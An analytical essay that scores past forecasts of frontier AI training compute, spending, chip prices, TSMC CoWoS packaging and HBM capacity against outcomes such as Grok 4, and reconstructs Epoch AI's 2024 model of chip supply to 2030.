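The two figures imply a run of $1 billion × 4e17 FLOP per dollar = 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5e26, or 1.25 times as much. The 2022 trend projection was more than six times too low for Grok 4, although it was made with two more years of data available.

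The agreement is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. Grok 4 used an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which would cost about $490 million at $2 an hour, about half of Cotra's $1 billion figure. At that price, each dollar bought about 1e18 FLOP, 2.5 times what she expected. A different rental price would change the size of both errors, but the run would have reached $1 billion only at about $4 an hour.

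Her forecast also looked less accurate in its early years. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Her forecasts included unreleased models, which she guessed could be two to eight times larger than published ones, so public cost estimates cannot show whether she was wrong. Her accuracy also depends on the date of comparison. Gemini Ultra, still the largest known run on 1 January 2025, used an eighth of 4e26 FLOP, although Grok 3, released that February, may already have been training.

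In 2022 Cotra revised her estimate of how much compute a dollar buys. She had based it on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and its successor, the A100, was two to three times more powerful per dollar. Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from about a third to perhaps a half. Together these corrections imply a 6- to 13.5-fold increase, and she raised her figure for 2025 by a factor of 9.5, to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar.

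| Price forecast | Spending in 2025 | FLOP per dollar | Implied run | Factor error against Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 FLOP | 1.25 |
| Cotra, 2020 | $300 million | 4e17 | 1.2e26 FLOP | 4.2 |
| Cotra, 2022 | $1 billion | 3.8e18 | 3.8e27 FLOP | 0.13 |
| Cotra, 2022 | $300 million | 3.8e18 | 1.1e27 FLOP | 0.44 |

Each correction was reasonable, but together they made the forecast worse. Grok 4 would have achieved 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar only if an H100-hour had cost about 53 cents. At that rate, it would take more than five years of continuous use to recover the price of even a $25,000 chip. Correcting only the price also removed the error that had offset her high spending figure. She did say in 2022 that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely after technology shares fell, but in a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence she again thought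 the largest run would probably exceed $1 billion by 2025.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts on existential risks. The tournament included a question on how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and another on the lowest price of computing power on a widely used processor.

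Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's. The superforecasters' median cost for 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median as $60 million. Most of these experts did not specialise in AI, and only five to seven AI specialists answered the relevant questions, so the $60 million median is weak evidence of what people in the field believed.

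| | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $60 million | GPT-4: $43–50 million in 2022; GPT-4.5: about $400 million |
| Most expensive run by 2030 | $100–180 million (both groups) | $100–180 million (both groups) | Grok 4: about $490 million in 2025, at $2 per H100-hour |
| Yearly growth in spending after 2024 | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | No final outcome yet |

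In early estimates, Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4 in 2022 at $43 million to $50 million. That was already more than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 before the tournament closed, although participants could not have known what OpenAI was spending. Epoch AI later put the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and presumably trained mostly in 2024, at about $400 million. That is 11 times the superforecasters' median and nearly 7 times the experts'. At the growth rate the superforecasters implied, a training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million.

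The superforecasters' median price forecast for 2024 converts to 7e17 FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range from 3.6e17 to 1.5e18. The question asked for a chip's retail price at release, so the comparable outcome uses peak speed. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate on that basis was already 4.2e18, six times the median and well above the range. Hadshar found that experts' forecasts on these inputs tended to be closer to Cotra's.

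Part of the price error came from old data. On one team, five of eight forecasters used an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those buyers could already get. The errors in spending had more to do with how participants read recent events. In written arguments that Hadshar collected, they said that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Others reasoned that cheaper chips would reduce the cost of training a given model, but developers mostly used the chips to train larger models.

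Discussion did not help much. According to a reader of the tournament's report who commented under the Planned Obsolescence post, the experts began with far higher cost forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after exchanging arguments. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less.

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 2.5e25 FLOP for 2024. Gemini Ultra, the largest known run at the end of that year, used only twice as much. However, GPT-4 had already used 2.1e25 FLOP, and the estimate of its cost dates its training to August 2022, so the medians implied almost no growth over more than two years. Grok 3 exceeded the implied figure 18-fold within two months of the deadline.

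A simple trend line would have done better on this question, and it did well across the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 resolved questions on AI, climate technology and weapons. Individual participants did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the groups' median forecasts showed no advantage over it. Many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which suit such an algorithm, so the result only modestly supports extrapolating training compute.

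### The argument that money would run out

Several analysts had concluded by then that rising costs would soon end the fast growth. Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that deep learning's growth in computation was "economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable". Like Carey, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET reasoned from affordability. They argued in 2022 that if the 2018 trend continued, spending would soon exceed what any company or government could pay. They also pointed to the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of making very large numbers of them work together, and they expected progress to depend more on better algorithms.

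The cost part of the argument can be reproduced from GPT-3's training run, which cost $4.6 million, or about $1 per 6.7e16 FLOP. At that price, a training run on OpenAI's 2018 trend line would have cost about $60 million in May 2020. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year and its price halves every 2.5 years, spending must grow 8.7-fold a year. By mid-2026, a single run would then cost about $30 trillion, as much as the yearly output of the United States.

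The next table shows when one training run would cost 1% of US output, or $300 billion, under different assumptions. Cotra used 1% as her ceiling, after comparing the budgets of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The faster price decline is the rate implied by the costs of GPT-3 and Grok 4, again at $2 per H100-hour.

| Growth of training compute | FLOP per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year | FLOP per dollar grows 1.7-fold a year |
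|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold a year, from the 2018 line | spring 2024 | late 2024 |
| Fivefold a year, from GPT-3 | autumn 2028 | autumn 2030 |

The growth rate was the premise that failed. Replacing the 2018 rate and starting point with fivefold growth from GPT-3 postpones the ceiling by more than four years. Keeping the 2018 line but accounting for the faster fall in prices postpones it by only about half a year. Lohn and Musser were right that nobody could sustain a doubling every 3.4 months, but the largest runs had already fallen far below that line. The cost of following it was no reason to expect the slower growth that replaced it to end soon.

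No training run came close enough to the $300 billion ceiling to show whether companies would spend that much. The cost of the largest run rose about 100-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 2.5-fold a year, but was still only about a six-hundredth of the ceiling. The price of compute fell faster than Cotra had assumed, but nearly two thirds of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending.

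One XPT team repeated the same mistake more directly. It cited a 2018 analysis that found the trend could last only a few more years, calculated that continuing it would require spending $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, and used this to argue for low forecasts. The calculation showed that the old trend had to break, as it already had, but not whether the next training run would cost $35 million or $400 million.

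### Crox's comparison of growth rates

Tom Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* extended the comparison to Cotra's report and judged both forecasters close on spending and price.

That judgment is generous. In the original settings of Davidson's model, the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of those chips used for training grows 55%, and world output grows 3%, so spending on training grows about 1.9-fold a year. Crox used Epoch AI's figure of roughly 2.5-fold, and over five years the difference compounds to a factor of about four. Cotra's average combines fourfold annual growth in spending until 2025 with a doubling every two years from then until 2040, and neither rate is close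 to 2.5-fold. For price, her 1.3-fold a year was slightly below the 1.35- to 1.6-fold in the data.

The bend affects the forecast more from here on. Cotra's 2020 figures, extended to 2030, give a largest training run of about 9e27 FLOP, only 18 times Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects a thousandfold increase in training compute over the largest models of 2025 if current trends continue, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

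Astral Codex Ten adds that both forecasters ignored the growing length of training runs. This is not clearly a mistake in Cotra's forecast. Her spending term is the cost of computation for the final run, and at a rental price, a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Her spending term therefore already includes growth in run length, and a separate term would count that growth twice. A separate term is needed only when spending means the cost of building the cluster, which is how Astral Codex Ten defines it.

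In his own update, Crox kept a version of the affordability argument. He expected compute growth to slow from fourfold a year to 3.25-fold between GPT-4 and the models of 2025, and to 2.5-fold by 2030, because data centres would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars each. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about 3.9-fold a year, so the first slowdown he predicted had not appeared by July 2025.

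A budget also has to cover more than the largest run. Training GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million, about 6% of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. A developer can therefore enlarge its biggest run for a while without a larger budget, by moving money from experiments and serving customers. A limit on total spending does not by itself determine the size of that run.

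## Packaging and memory capacity: the forecasts of 2023

By mid-2023, AI developers wanted to buy more chips than the industry could make, so supply limited their growth more than budgets did. In *AI Capacity Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report that assessed the supply of the H100's inputs, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) expected the Nvidia chip to stay sold out until early 2024. Logic wafers were plentiful because weak phone and PC sales had left TSMC's 5 nm lines running at less than 70% of capacity. Nvidia was ordering processor dies early and storing them at TSMC until they could be packaged. HBM was scarce, but output was rising. CoWoS packaging was the tightest input. AI chips already used most of it, so TSMC had no idle CoWoS lines to switch to AI chips.

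### Forecasts of CoWoS capacity

Analysts estimate TSMC's CoWoS capacity largely from what equipment makers and customers tell them, and their 2023 forecasts for the end of 2024 differed by a factor of two.

In June 2023, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce forecast in *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) that packaging capacity would reach 12,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. It expected advanced packaging capacity to grow by 30 to 40% in 2024, which would bring it to about 16,000. The trade newspaper DigiTimes reported similar numbers. It said TSMC planned to expand from 8,000 wafers a month to 11,000 at the end of 2023 and 14,500 to 16,600 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*. Another DigiTimes report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs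 Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*, gave about 20,000 for the end of 2024.

TSMC was more optimistic. On 20 July, chief executive C. C. Wei told investors in the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 and that the shortage would ease "probably towards the end of next year". In August, JPMorgan forecast 28,000 to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, as reported in TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023).

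*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a retrospective from the consultancy Creative Strategies, describes another forecast from August 2023, which it attributes only to a third party. In that forecast, packaging capacity would rise from about 15,000 wafers a month to 20,000–25,000 in the second half of 2024 and 25,000–30,000 in 2025, and packaging was unlikely to be a meaningful bottleneck after 2024. This was close to what Wei had told investors a month earlier.

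Forecasts rose quickly over the following months. In November, TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) forecast a capacity of 35,000 for 2024, after the five customers named in the title had ordered more. The following March, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) reported that capacity might exceed 40,000 by the end of the year.

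### How much capacity TSMC built

Epoch AI estimates year-end CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month for 2023, 35,000–40,000 for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025. The 2023 range agrees with TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Doubles CoWoS Capacity while Amkor, ASE also Enter Advanced Packaging* (2024), which put capacity in December 2023 at 14,000–15,000.

The 2025 figure is less reliable. *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which Nenni posted on the industry forum SemiWiki around the end of 2024, lists the same number as an estimate, so scoring old forecasts against it partly means comparing them with a newer forecast. An undated TrendForce article, apparently written in late 2025, puts capacity at the time at 75,000–80,000, which is probably the better figure.

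The table uses the middle of each range. The outcomes are 14,500 for 2023, 37,500 for 2024, and both 70,000 and 77,500 for 2025.

| Forecast | Target date | Wafers a month | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, June 2023 | End of 2023 | 12,000 | 1.2 |
| DigiTimes, lower report, 2023 | End of 2023 | 11,000 | 1.3 |
| DigiTimes, lower report, 2023 | End of 2024 | 14,500–16,600 | 2.4 |
| TrendForce, June 2023 | End of 2024 | about 16,000 (implied) | 2.3 |
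| DigiTimes, higher report, 2023 | End of 2024 | 20,000 | 1.9 |
| Third party quoted by Bajarin, August 2023 | Second half of 2024 | 20,000–25,000 | 1.7 |
| TSMC, July 2023 | End of 2024 | about 29,000 (twice the 2023 outcome) | 1.3 |
| JPMorgan, August 2023 | End of 2024 | 28,000–30,000 | 1.3 |
| TrendForce, November 2023 | 2024 | 35,000 | 1.1 |
| TrendForce, March 2024 | End of 2024 | over 40,000 | 0.9 |
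| Third party quoted by Bajarin, August 2023 | 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 2.5–2.8 |

Bajarin calculates that the last forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2, but compares it with a January 2025 forecast of more than 80,000 wafers, not with an outcome. The error could still be that large, because the 2023 forecast covered the whole industry and the outcomes in the table are for TSMC alone. DIGITIMES expected the packaging companies Amkor and ASE to have a combined capacity of another 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If they did, the 2023 forecast was too low by a factor of more than 3.

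The third-party forecast implied growth of about 1.35-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, but TSMC's capacity grew 2.2- to 2.3-fold a year. Assuming that Wei's doubling would happen twice would have given a forecast of 58,000 wafers for the end of 2025, which was too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. One announced doubling is weak evidence of a trend, but in this case extrapolating it was more accurate than the more detailed supply forecast.

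### Wafers and finished chips

A forecast of packaging wafers is not enough to give the number of chips, because larger interposers mean fewer chips per wafer, as TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) pointed out. The reticle limit, the largest area a lithography tool can print at once, is 26 by 33 millimetres. In 2023 the largest interposers, for AMD's MI300, were about 3.5 times that size, according to Patel and colleagues. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports volume production at 5.5 times. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 23 of the smaller interposers or 14 of the larger ones. The larger interposers hold more computing silicon, so computing power per wafer falls less than the number of interposers does, if it falls at all.

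JPMorgan's forecast shows how large the errors can be in converting packaging wafers to chips. Its wafer figure was too low, but its chip figures look too high. TrendForce reports that the bank expected TSMC to make 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s in 2023 and to supply Nvidia with 4.1 to 4.2 million in 2024, or about 6 million over the two years. However, the world's total chip stock at the end of 2023 was only about 1.57 million H100e, and as of October 2025 Nvidia had counted only 4 million Hopper chips shipped outside China. JPMorgan may have counted older Nvidia chips as H100s, but those and the chips sold in China would have to account for a large gap between its forecast and these figures.

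### Forecasts of high-bandwidth memory

HBM forecasts are harder to score, partly because they come in different units. Bits or gigabytes measure the amount of memory, wafers measure the factory capacity used to make it, and revenue is the amount sold multiplied by the price.

TrendForce made the clearest forecast in gigabytes in June 2023. It expected AI chips to carry 290 million GB of HBM in 2023, nearly 60% more than the year before, and expected that total to grow by 30% or more in 2024, to at least 377 million GB. Chip sales allow a rough check. The world's chip stock grew by about 5.3 million H100e in 2024, which would have needed about 425 million GB at the H100's 80 GB per chip. This is about 1.1 times the forecast minimum, a small factor error that is consistent with growth of "30% or more".

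By the same calculation, the chips sold in 2025 needed about 1.05 billion GB of memory, 2.5 times as much as in 2024. This estimate is rough because chips differ in how much memory they have per unit of computing power. Extending TrendForce's 30% growth for another year would have given a figure too low by a factor of about two, although TrendForce did not make that forecast.

The 2023 statements about wafers covered market shares and plans but gave no volumes to score. TrendForce (2023) expected SK Hynix and Samsung to hold about 95% of the HBM market in 2023 and 2024. Micron told investors that its HBM revenue would be "substantially larger in 2025" than in 2024. Patel and colleagues doubted that Micron could catch up so quickly, because it was still struggling to make the best version of an older generation.

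Revenue is better documented. Micron estimated the whole HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, figures that Epoch AI uses to measure supply. By these figures, revenue grew 1.9-fold, while the chip-based estimate of gigabytes grew 2.5-fold. Either the price per gigabyte fell by about a fifth or the chip-based estimate of growth is too high.

Bajarin quotes a late 2023 forecast that sales of all kinds of memory would total $130 billion in 2024. Actual sales were $165 billion. A forecast published in 2024 put 2025 sales at $206 billion, while Bajarin estimates $230–240 billion. The forecasts were too low by factors of about 1.3 and 1.1, but these errors are weak evidence about HBM. The 2024 miss was $35 billion, nearly twice that year's entire HBM market, so at least half of it came from ordinary memory. Analysts had treated the rise in memory sales as a recovery that would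 level off once prices returned to normal.

### How capacity grew so fast

In 2023 TSMC had far more room for packaging than tools to fill it. Patel and colleagues estimated that the cleanroom at its Zhunan packaging plant, which opened that June, could hold equipment for up to 1 million wafers a year, or 83,000 a month. CoWoS had to share this space with other kinds of packaging, but it was still many times the CoWoS capacity of the time. TSMC mainly needed machines, and *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes rush orders to equipment makers that July. Some tools could also come from lines for fan-out packaging, a method TSMC used mainly for phone processors, because these lines had spare capacity and share several steps with CoWoS.

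In August 2024 TSMC also bought an existing display-panel plant in Tainan from Innolux, a Taiwanese company. Chen and Shen reported in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* that the plant would help TSMC reach that figure. According to Wccftech's *TSMC’s AI Chip Capacity Growth Ahead Of Schedule Says Morgan Stanley*, Morgan Stanley moved its forecast of 80,000 wafers a month forward from 2026 to 2025, partly because of the purchase. However, Nenni expected only small-scale production there by the end of 2025, and the late 2025 TrendForce article describes equipment as just starting to arrive. Most of the growth up to that point must have come from other sites.

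New buildings took longer, though TSMC sped up their construction. In September 2024 its head of advanced packaging, Jun He, said that the company had cut the time to build a packaging plant to less than two years, down from three to five, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024).

Other companies took over part of the CoWoS work, which has two stages. The first attaches the dies to the interposer wafer, and the second mounts the cut-up pieces on a substrate that connects them to a circuit board. TrendForce reported that TSMC kept the first stage in-house and gave some of the second to outside packagers. Nvidia also went to such companies directly. Amkor began to provide capacity in late 2023, and an ASE subsidiary was due to follow in early 2024.

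Memory makers could expand HBM production without waiting for new factories because HBM is made of stacked DRAM, which they already produced in very large volumes. Bajarin notes that HBM took capacity that would otherwise have gone to conventional memory. The companies still needed equipment to stack and connect the dies, which Patel and colleagues considered the main difficulty in making HBM.

### Planned capacity depends on expected demand

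The forecasts of 2023 mistakenly treat a supplier's planned capacity as a limit on the world's chip supply, when the plan depends on how many chips the supplier expects to sell. Wei told investors in the July call that TSMC worked out with customers how much packaging they needed, based on their orders for logic wafers. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company estimated AI demand by assuming that AI chips would make up a certain share of data-centre processors, but could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out the following year.

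TSMC based its mid-2023 packaging plans on a cautious demand forecast, converted into wafers, so an analyst who treated those plans as a ceiling on AI chips was relying on that forecast. TSMC raised its plans when customers ordered more, and TrendForce's November 2023 report attributes the higher 2024 figure to those orders.

Even TSMC's public targets were a poor guide to later capacity. In May 2024 the company planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% a year through 2026, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% every year through 2026* (2024). Growth of exactly 60% a year from December 2023 would have brought capacity to 37,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but TSMC reached about that level at the end of 2024. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that in 2026 the company gave a growth rate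 of more than 80% a year for 2022 to 2027.

Wei also kept pushing back his estimate of when the shortage would end. He had first put it near the end of 2024. In January 2024 he expected the shortage to last into 2025, as quoted in Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. By July he hoped supply would match demand in 2025 or 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. In July 2026 he still called capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026).

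JPMorgan estimated a CoWoS shortage of 20 to 30% in August 2023. In June 2026, when capacity was about ten times as large, investors quoted by TrendForce still put the gap at around 20%. The 2023 forecasts had underestimated supply, and demand by even more. In August 2026, Jun He finally described CoWoS as very close to meeting demand, but named memory and substrates as bottlenecks.

### What tools and floor space do fix

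A good reply to this criticism is that, over a few quarters, the number of installed tools does limit output, however much customers are willing to pay. In mid-2023 Nvidia had buyers waiting and processor dies in storage, but it could not get enough of the dies packaged. The tools TSMC ordered in March 2024 were due for delivery in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce. By that autumn, TechPowerUp reported, equipment makers' delivery schedules for 2025 were essentially full. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported that lead times in 2026 were still at least seven to nine months.

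Forecasts improved once TSMC had ordered more of the equipment. Those from November 2023 and March 2024 were within about 10% of the outcome for 2024. For the end of 2025, forecasts made during 2024 ranged from Chen and Shen's 60,000 wafers a month to Citi's 90,000–100,000, which SemiMedia reported. Dividing 77,500 by these forecasts gives factor errors from 1.3 to 0.8, much closer to 1 than the 2.8 for the forecast of August 2023. The forecasts of 11,000 and 12,000 for the end of 2023 were made only about half a year ahead but were still too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, perhaps because TSMC could adapt tools it already owned.

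TrendForce made its June 2023 growth forecast conditional on equipment being ready. Equipment supply was a constraint for the next few quarters, but the end of 2024 was eighteen months away, so TSMC had time to order and receive more tools.

Delivery times for packaging tools limit the largest training runs for longer than they limit packaging itself, because the packaged chips must still be sold, installed and used for training. If a tool takes eight months to arrive and these later steps take about eight more, the total is about 16 months, not counting the time needed to install and test the tool. A packaging tool that TSMC orders in December 2026 can therefore do little for a run that ends before about April 2028.

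## Epoch AI's 2024 model of chip supply to 2030

Tool orders and floor space help to forecast packaging capacity a few quarters ahead, but a forecast for 2030 has to assume a growth rate. In August 2024, Epoch AI published such a forecast in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It considered four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency (delays that arise because some steps of training have to wait for others). For chips, Epoch AI used the extrapolated trend to estimate how many would be required, and separately used a supply model to estimate the largest run that factories could support.

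### The chips that the trend requires

The trend calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8e25 FLOP to train. Six years of growth at 4.1-fold a year give

3.8e25 × 4.1^6 = 1.8e29 FLOP

or about 2e29 after rounding, some 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. To convert this into chips, Epoch AI assumed a six-month run with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. One H100 then performs 2e15 × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds = 1.3e22 FLOP, so the run needs 16 million H100e, which Epoch AI describes as almost 20 million. If one developer can obtain at most a fifth of the world's chips, the world needs close to 100 million.

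That is more than sixty times the 1.57 million H100e in the world's chip stock at the end of 2023. If chips keep getting about 40% faster each year, as they have historically, a chip made in 2030 would be 7.5 times as fast as one made in 2024. Larger production would have to provide the rest of the increase. A three-month run of the same size would need about 30 million H100e, at a hardware cost of around $200 billion, and doubling the run's length would halve that cost.

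### How fast chip output could grow

Epoch AI expected CoWoS packaging and HBM to limit chip output, and projected that the number of AI dies produced would grow by 30 to 100% a year. TSMC was planning to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and its recent expansions had ranged from 30 to 100%. SK Hynix projected that HBM demand would grow 60% a year, probably measured in revenue, while an analyst firm expected HBM production volume to grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028.

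Forecasts of demand pointed to similar rates. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year for five years. Epoch AI allowed for rising prices and estimated that the number of chips would grow about 35% a year. (The formula in its notes subtracts only five percentage points, which would give 45%, but the final range covers both figures.) AMD expected the market for data-centre chips to grow 70% a year, which Epoch AI converted to about 60% growth in volume.

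In the model, the supply of logic wafers limits how many dies can be made. Epoch AI estimated leading-edge output in early 2024 at 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month and projected that it would grow 5 to 20% a year. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending had grown 15% a year and its wafer capacity 8%. At the same ratio, spending growth of 50% would imply capacity growth of 27%, but Epoch AI chose a lower range. It projected a total of 10 to 37 million wafers from 2024 to 2030. The low end follows from the lowest inputs, since 1.2 million wafers in the first year, growing 5% a year, add up to 9.8 million over seven years.

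Epoch AI expected about 20% of these wafers to go to AI chips. Its appendix states that the wafer ceiling had no significant effect on the results by 2030, and the reason is clear from its other figures. One wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies, so the 2 million H100s expected for 2024 would need about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's N5 output. If die output grew 60% a year, AI chips would need 1.2 million wafers in 2030. Epoch AI's central estimate of N5 and N3 output in early 2024 was 2.2 million wafers a year, which would rise to between 2.9 and 6.6 million by 2030 under its range of growth rates. AI chips would therefore take 18 to 41% of the supply that year and about a sixth of all wafers over the seven years, close to the 20% that Epoch AI assumed. AI chips would need most of the supply only if die output doubled every year, which would require 4.6 million wafers in 2030.

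Chips remain in the stock once sold, and Epoch AI assumed that new ones would become 44% faster each year. The computing power added each year is therefore 1.9 (1.3 × 1.44) to 2.9 (2 × 1.44) times what was added the year before. The next table is a rough reconstruction of the chip stock. It starts with 2.5 million H100e at the beginning of 2024, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 million, and adds 2 million H100s that year.

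| Yearly growth of die output | World chip stock, end of 2029 | World chip stock, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99 million H100e | 185 million H100e |
| 60% | 230 million H100e | 530 million H100e |
| 100% | 610 million H100e | 1,750 million H100e |

### From the world's chips to one run

Only part of this stock can go to a single training run. The full calculation is

largest run = chip stock × lab share × run share × peak speed × utilisation × run time

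where lab share is the fraction of the world's stock that one developer can use, and run share is the fraction of that developer's chips that goes to its largest run.

To work out the lab share, Epoch AI estimated how many chips the biggest companies had at the start of 2024. Google had the most, with 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e, while Meta and Microsoft each had 150,000 to 600,000. Epoch AI's best guess for Google's share was 33%, with a range of 20 to 50%. Its main text gave a range of 10 to 40% for any one developer.

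The run share of 80% came from a short argument about how developers divide computing between training and inference, the work of running finished models for users. If a developer uses equal amounts of computing for both in 2029 and its training compute grows fourfold by 2030, training the new models will take four times as much computing as serving the 2029 models. Training therefore gets four fifths of the total. (Epoch AI describes the split as one quarter and three quarters, which would give 75%.) Multiplying 33% by 80% gives 26% of the world's chips for the largest run, with a range from 16 to 40%.

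The supply estimate therefore depends slightly on the trend, because the 80% figure assumes that training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. With 2.5-fold growth, the same argument gives 71%. A larger weakness is that the argument leaves no chips for the many experiments researchers run before and alongside a final training run.

Epoch AI assumed that training runs would last two to nine months. When hardware and algorithms improve quickly, developers have a reason to keep runs short, because a run that starts later can use the improvements. If progress slows, developers gain less by starting later, and longer runs make more sense.

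These parts are enough to reproduce the published results. Epoch AI projected that the world's chips could perform between 2e30 and 4e31 FLOP a year, and the middle column below uses the geometric mean of the two.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World computing supply per year | 2e30 FLOP | 9e30 FLOP | 4e31 FLOP |
| Chip stock, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation | 79 million H100e | 350 million H100e | 1,600 million H100e |
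| 26% of that stock | 21 million H100e | 92 million H100e | 410 million H100e |
| Chips for one run, as published | 20 million H100e | 100 million H100e | 400 million H100e |
| Largest run, as published | 1e29 FLOP | 9e29 FLOP | 5e30 FLOP |
| Run length that the two published figures imply | 2.4 months | 4.3 months | 5.9 months |

The study uses the figure of 100 million H100e for two different quantities. In the trend extrapolation, it is the number of chips the whole world would need for one developer to train a model with 2e29 FLOP. In the supply model, it is the number that a single training run could use, which implies a world stock of about 385 million. The median supply is therefore almost four times the requirement.

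### Where the fifty-fold range comes from

The published range of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP is an 80% interval. The table shows how much the result changes when one assumption moves from the bottom to the top of its range.

| Assumption | Range | Highest result ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of die output | 30–100% a year | 9 |
| Fraction of the world's chips in one run | 16–40% | 2.5 |
| Run length | 2–9 months | 4.5 |

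Growth in die production contributes most to the forecast's range because it compounds. After six years, yearly output is 13 times higher at the top growth rate than at the bottom one, although the chip stock differs less because it includes earlier production. The wafer assumptions add little to the range because the ceiling they set rarely limits production.

Multiplying the three ratios gives about 100, twice the published range. Epoch AI drew the inputs at random from distributions, and few draws put every input at the same extreme. It also correlated some inputs, and one of the correlations appears to have the wrong sign. The published table lists a correlation of +0.5 between die growth and run length, with the explanation that developers would train for longer if chip manufacturing were a tight constraint. That reasoning implies a negative correlation, because slow die growth would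 go with long runs.

The sign of the correlation between the number of chips and run length strongly affects the width of the training compute interval. If the number of chips varies twentyfold and run length 4.5-fold, both with lognormal distributions, a correlation of +0.5 produces a 53-fold range in training compute, close to the published range. With no correlation the range would be about 29-fold, and with −0.5 about 13-fold. This calculation ignores the model's other correlations, so the match may be partly chance.

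The low end of the published range is probably too pessimistic. It assumes the equivalent of 20 million H100s and a training run of 2.4 months, but a developer short of chips could train for six months and reach 2.5e29 FLOP, slightly more than the trend requires.

### A test of whether the trend is possible

Epoch AI used the supply model to test the trend, and did not forecast that any developer would train a model with 9e29 FLOP. Its main conclusion was that training runs of up to 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. The study mostly did not address whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for such a run.

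Epoch AI calculated that a developer using a quarter of the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 for six months could complete a training run of 6e27 FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26. As a forecast of the largest run, 6e27 would have had a factor error of 0.08, but it was a reasonable estimate of what the hardware allowed. No developer had gathered half a million H100s for one run by then, and the existing chips were being used for other work.

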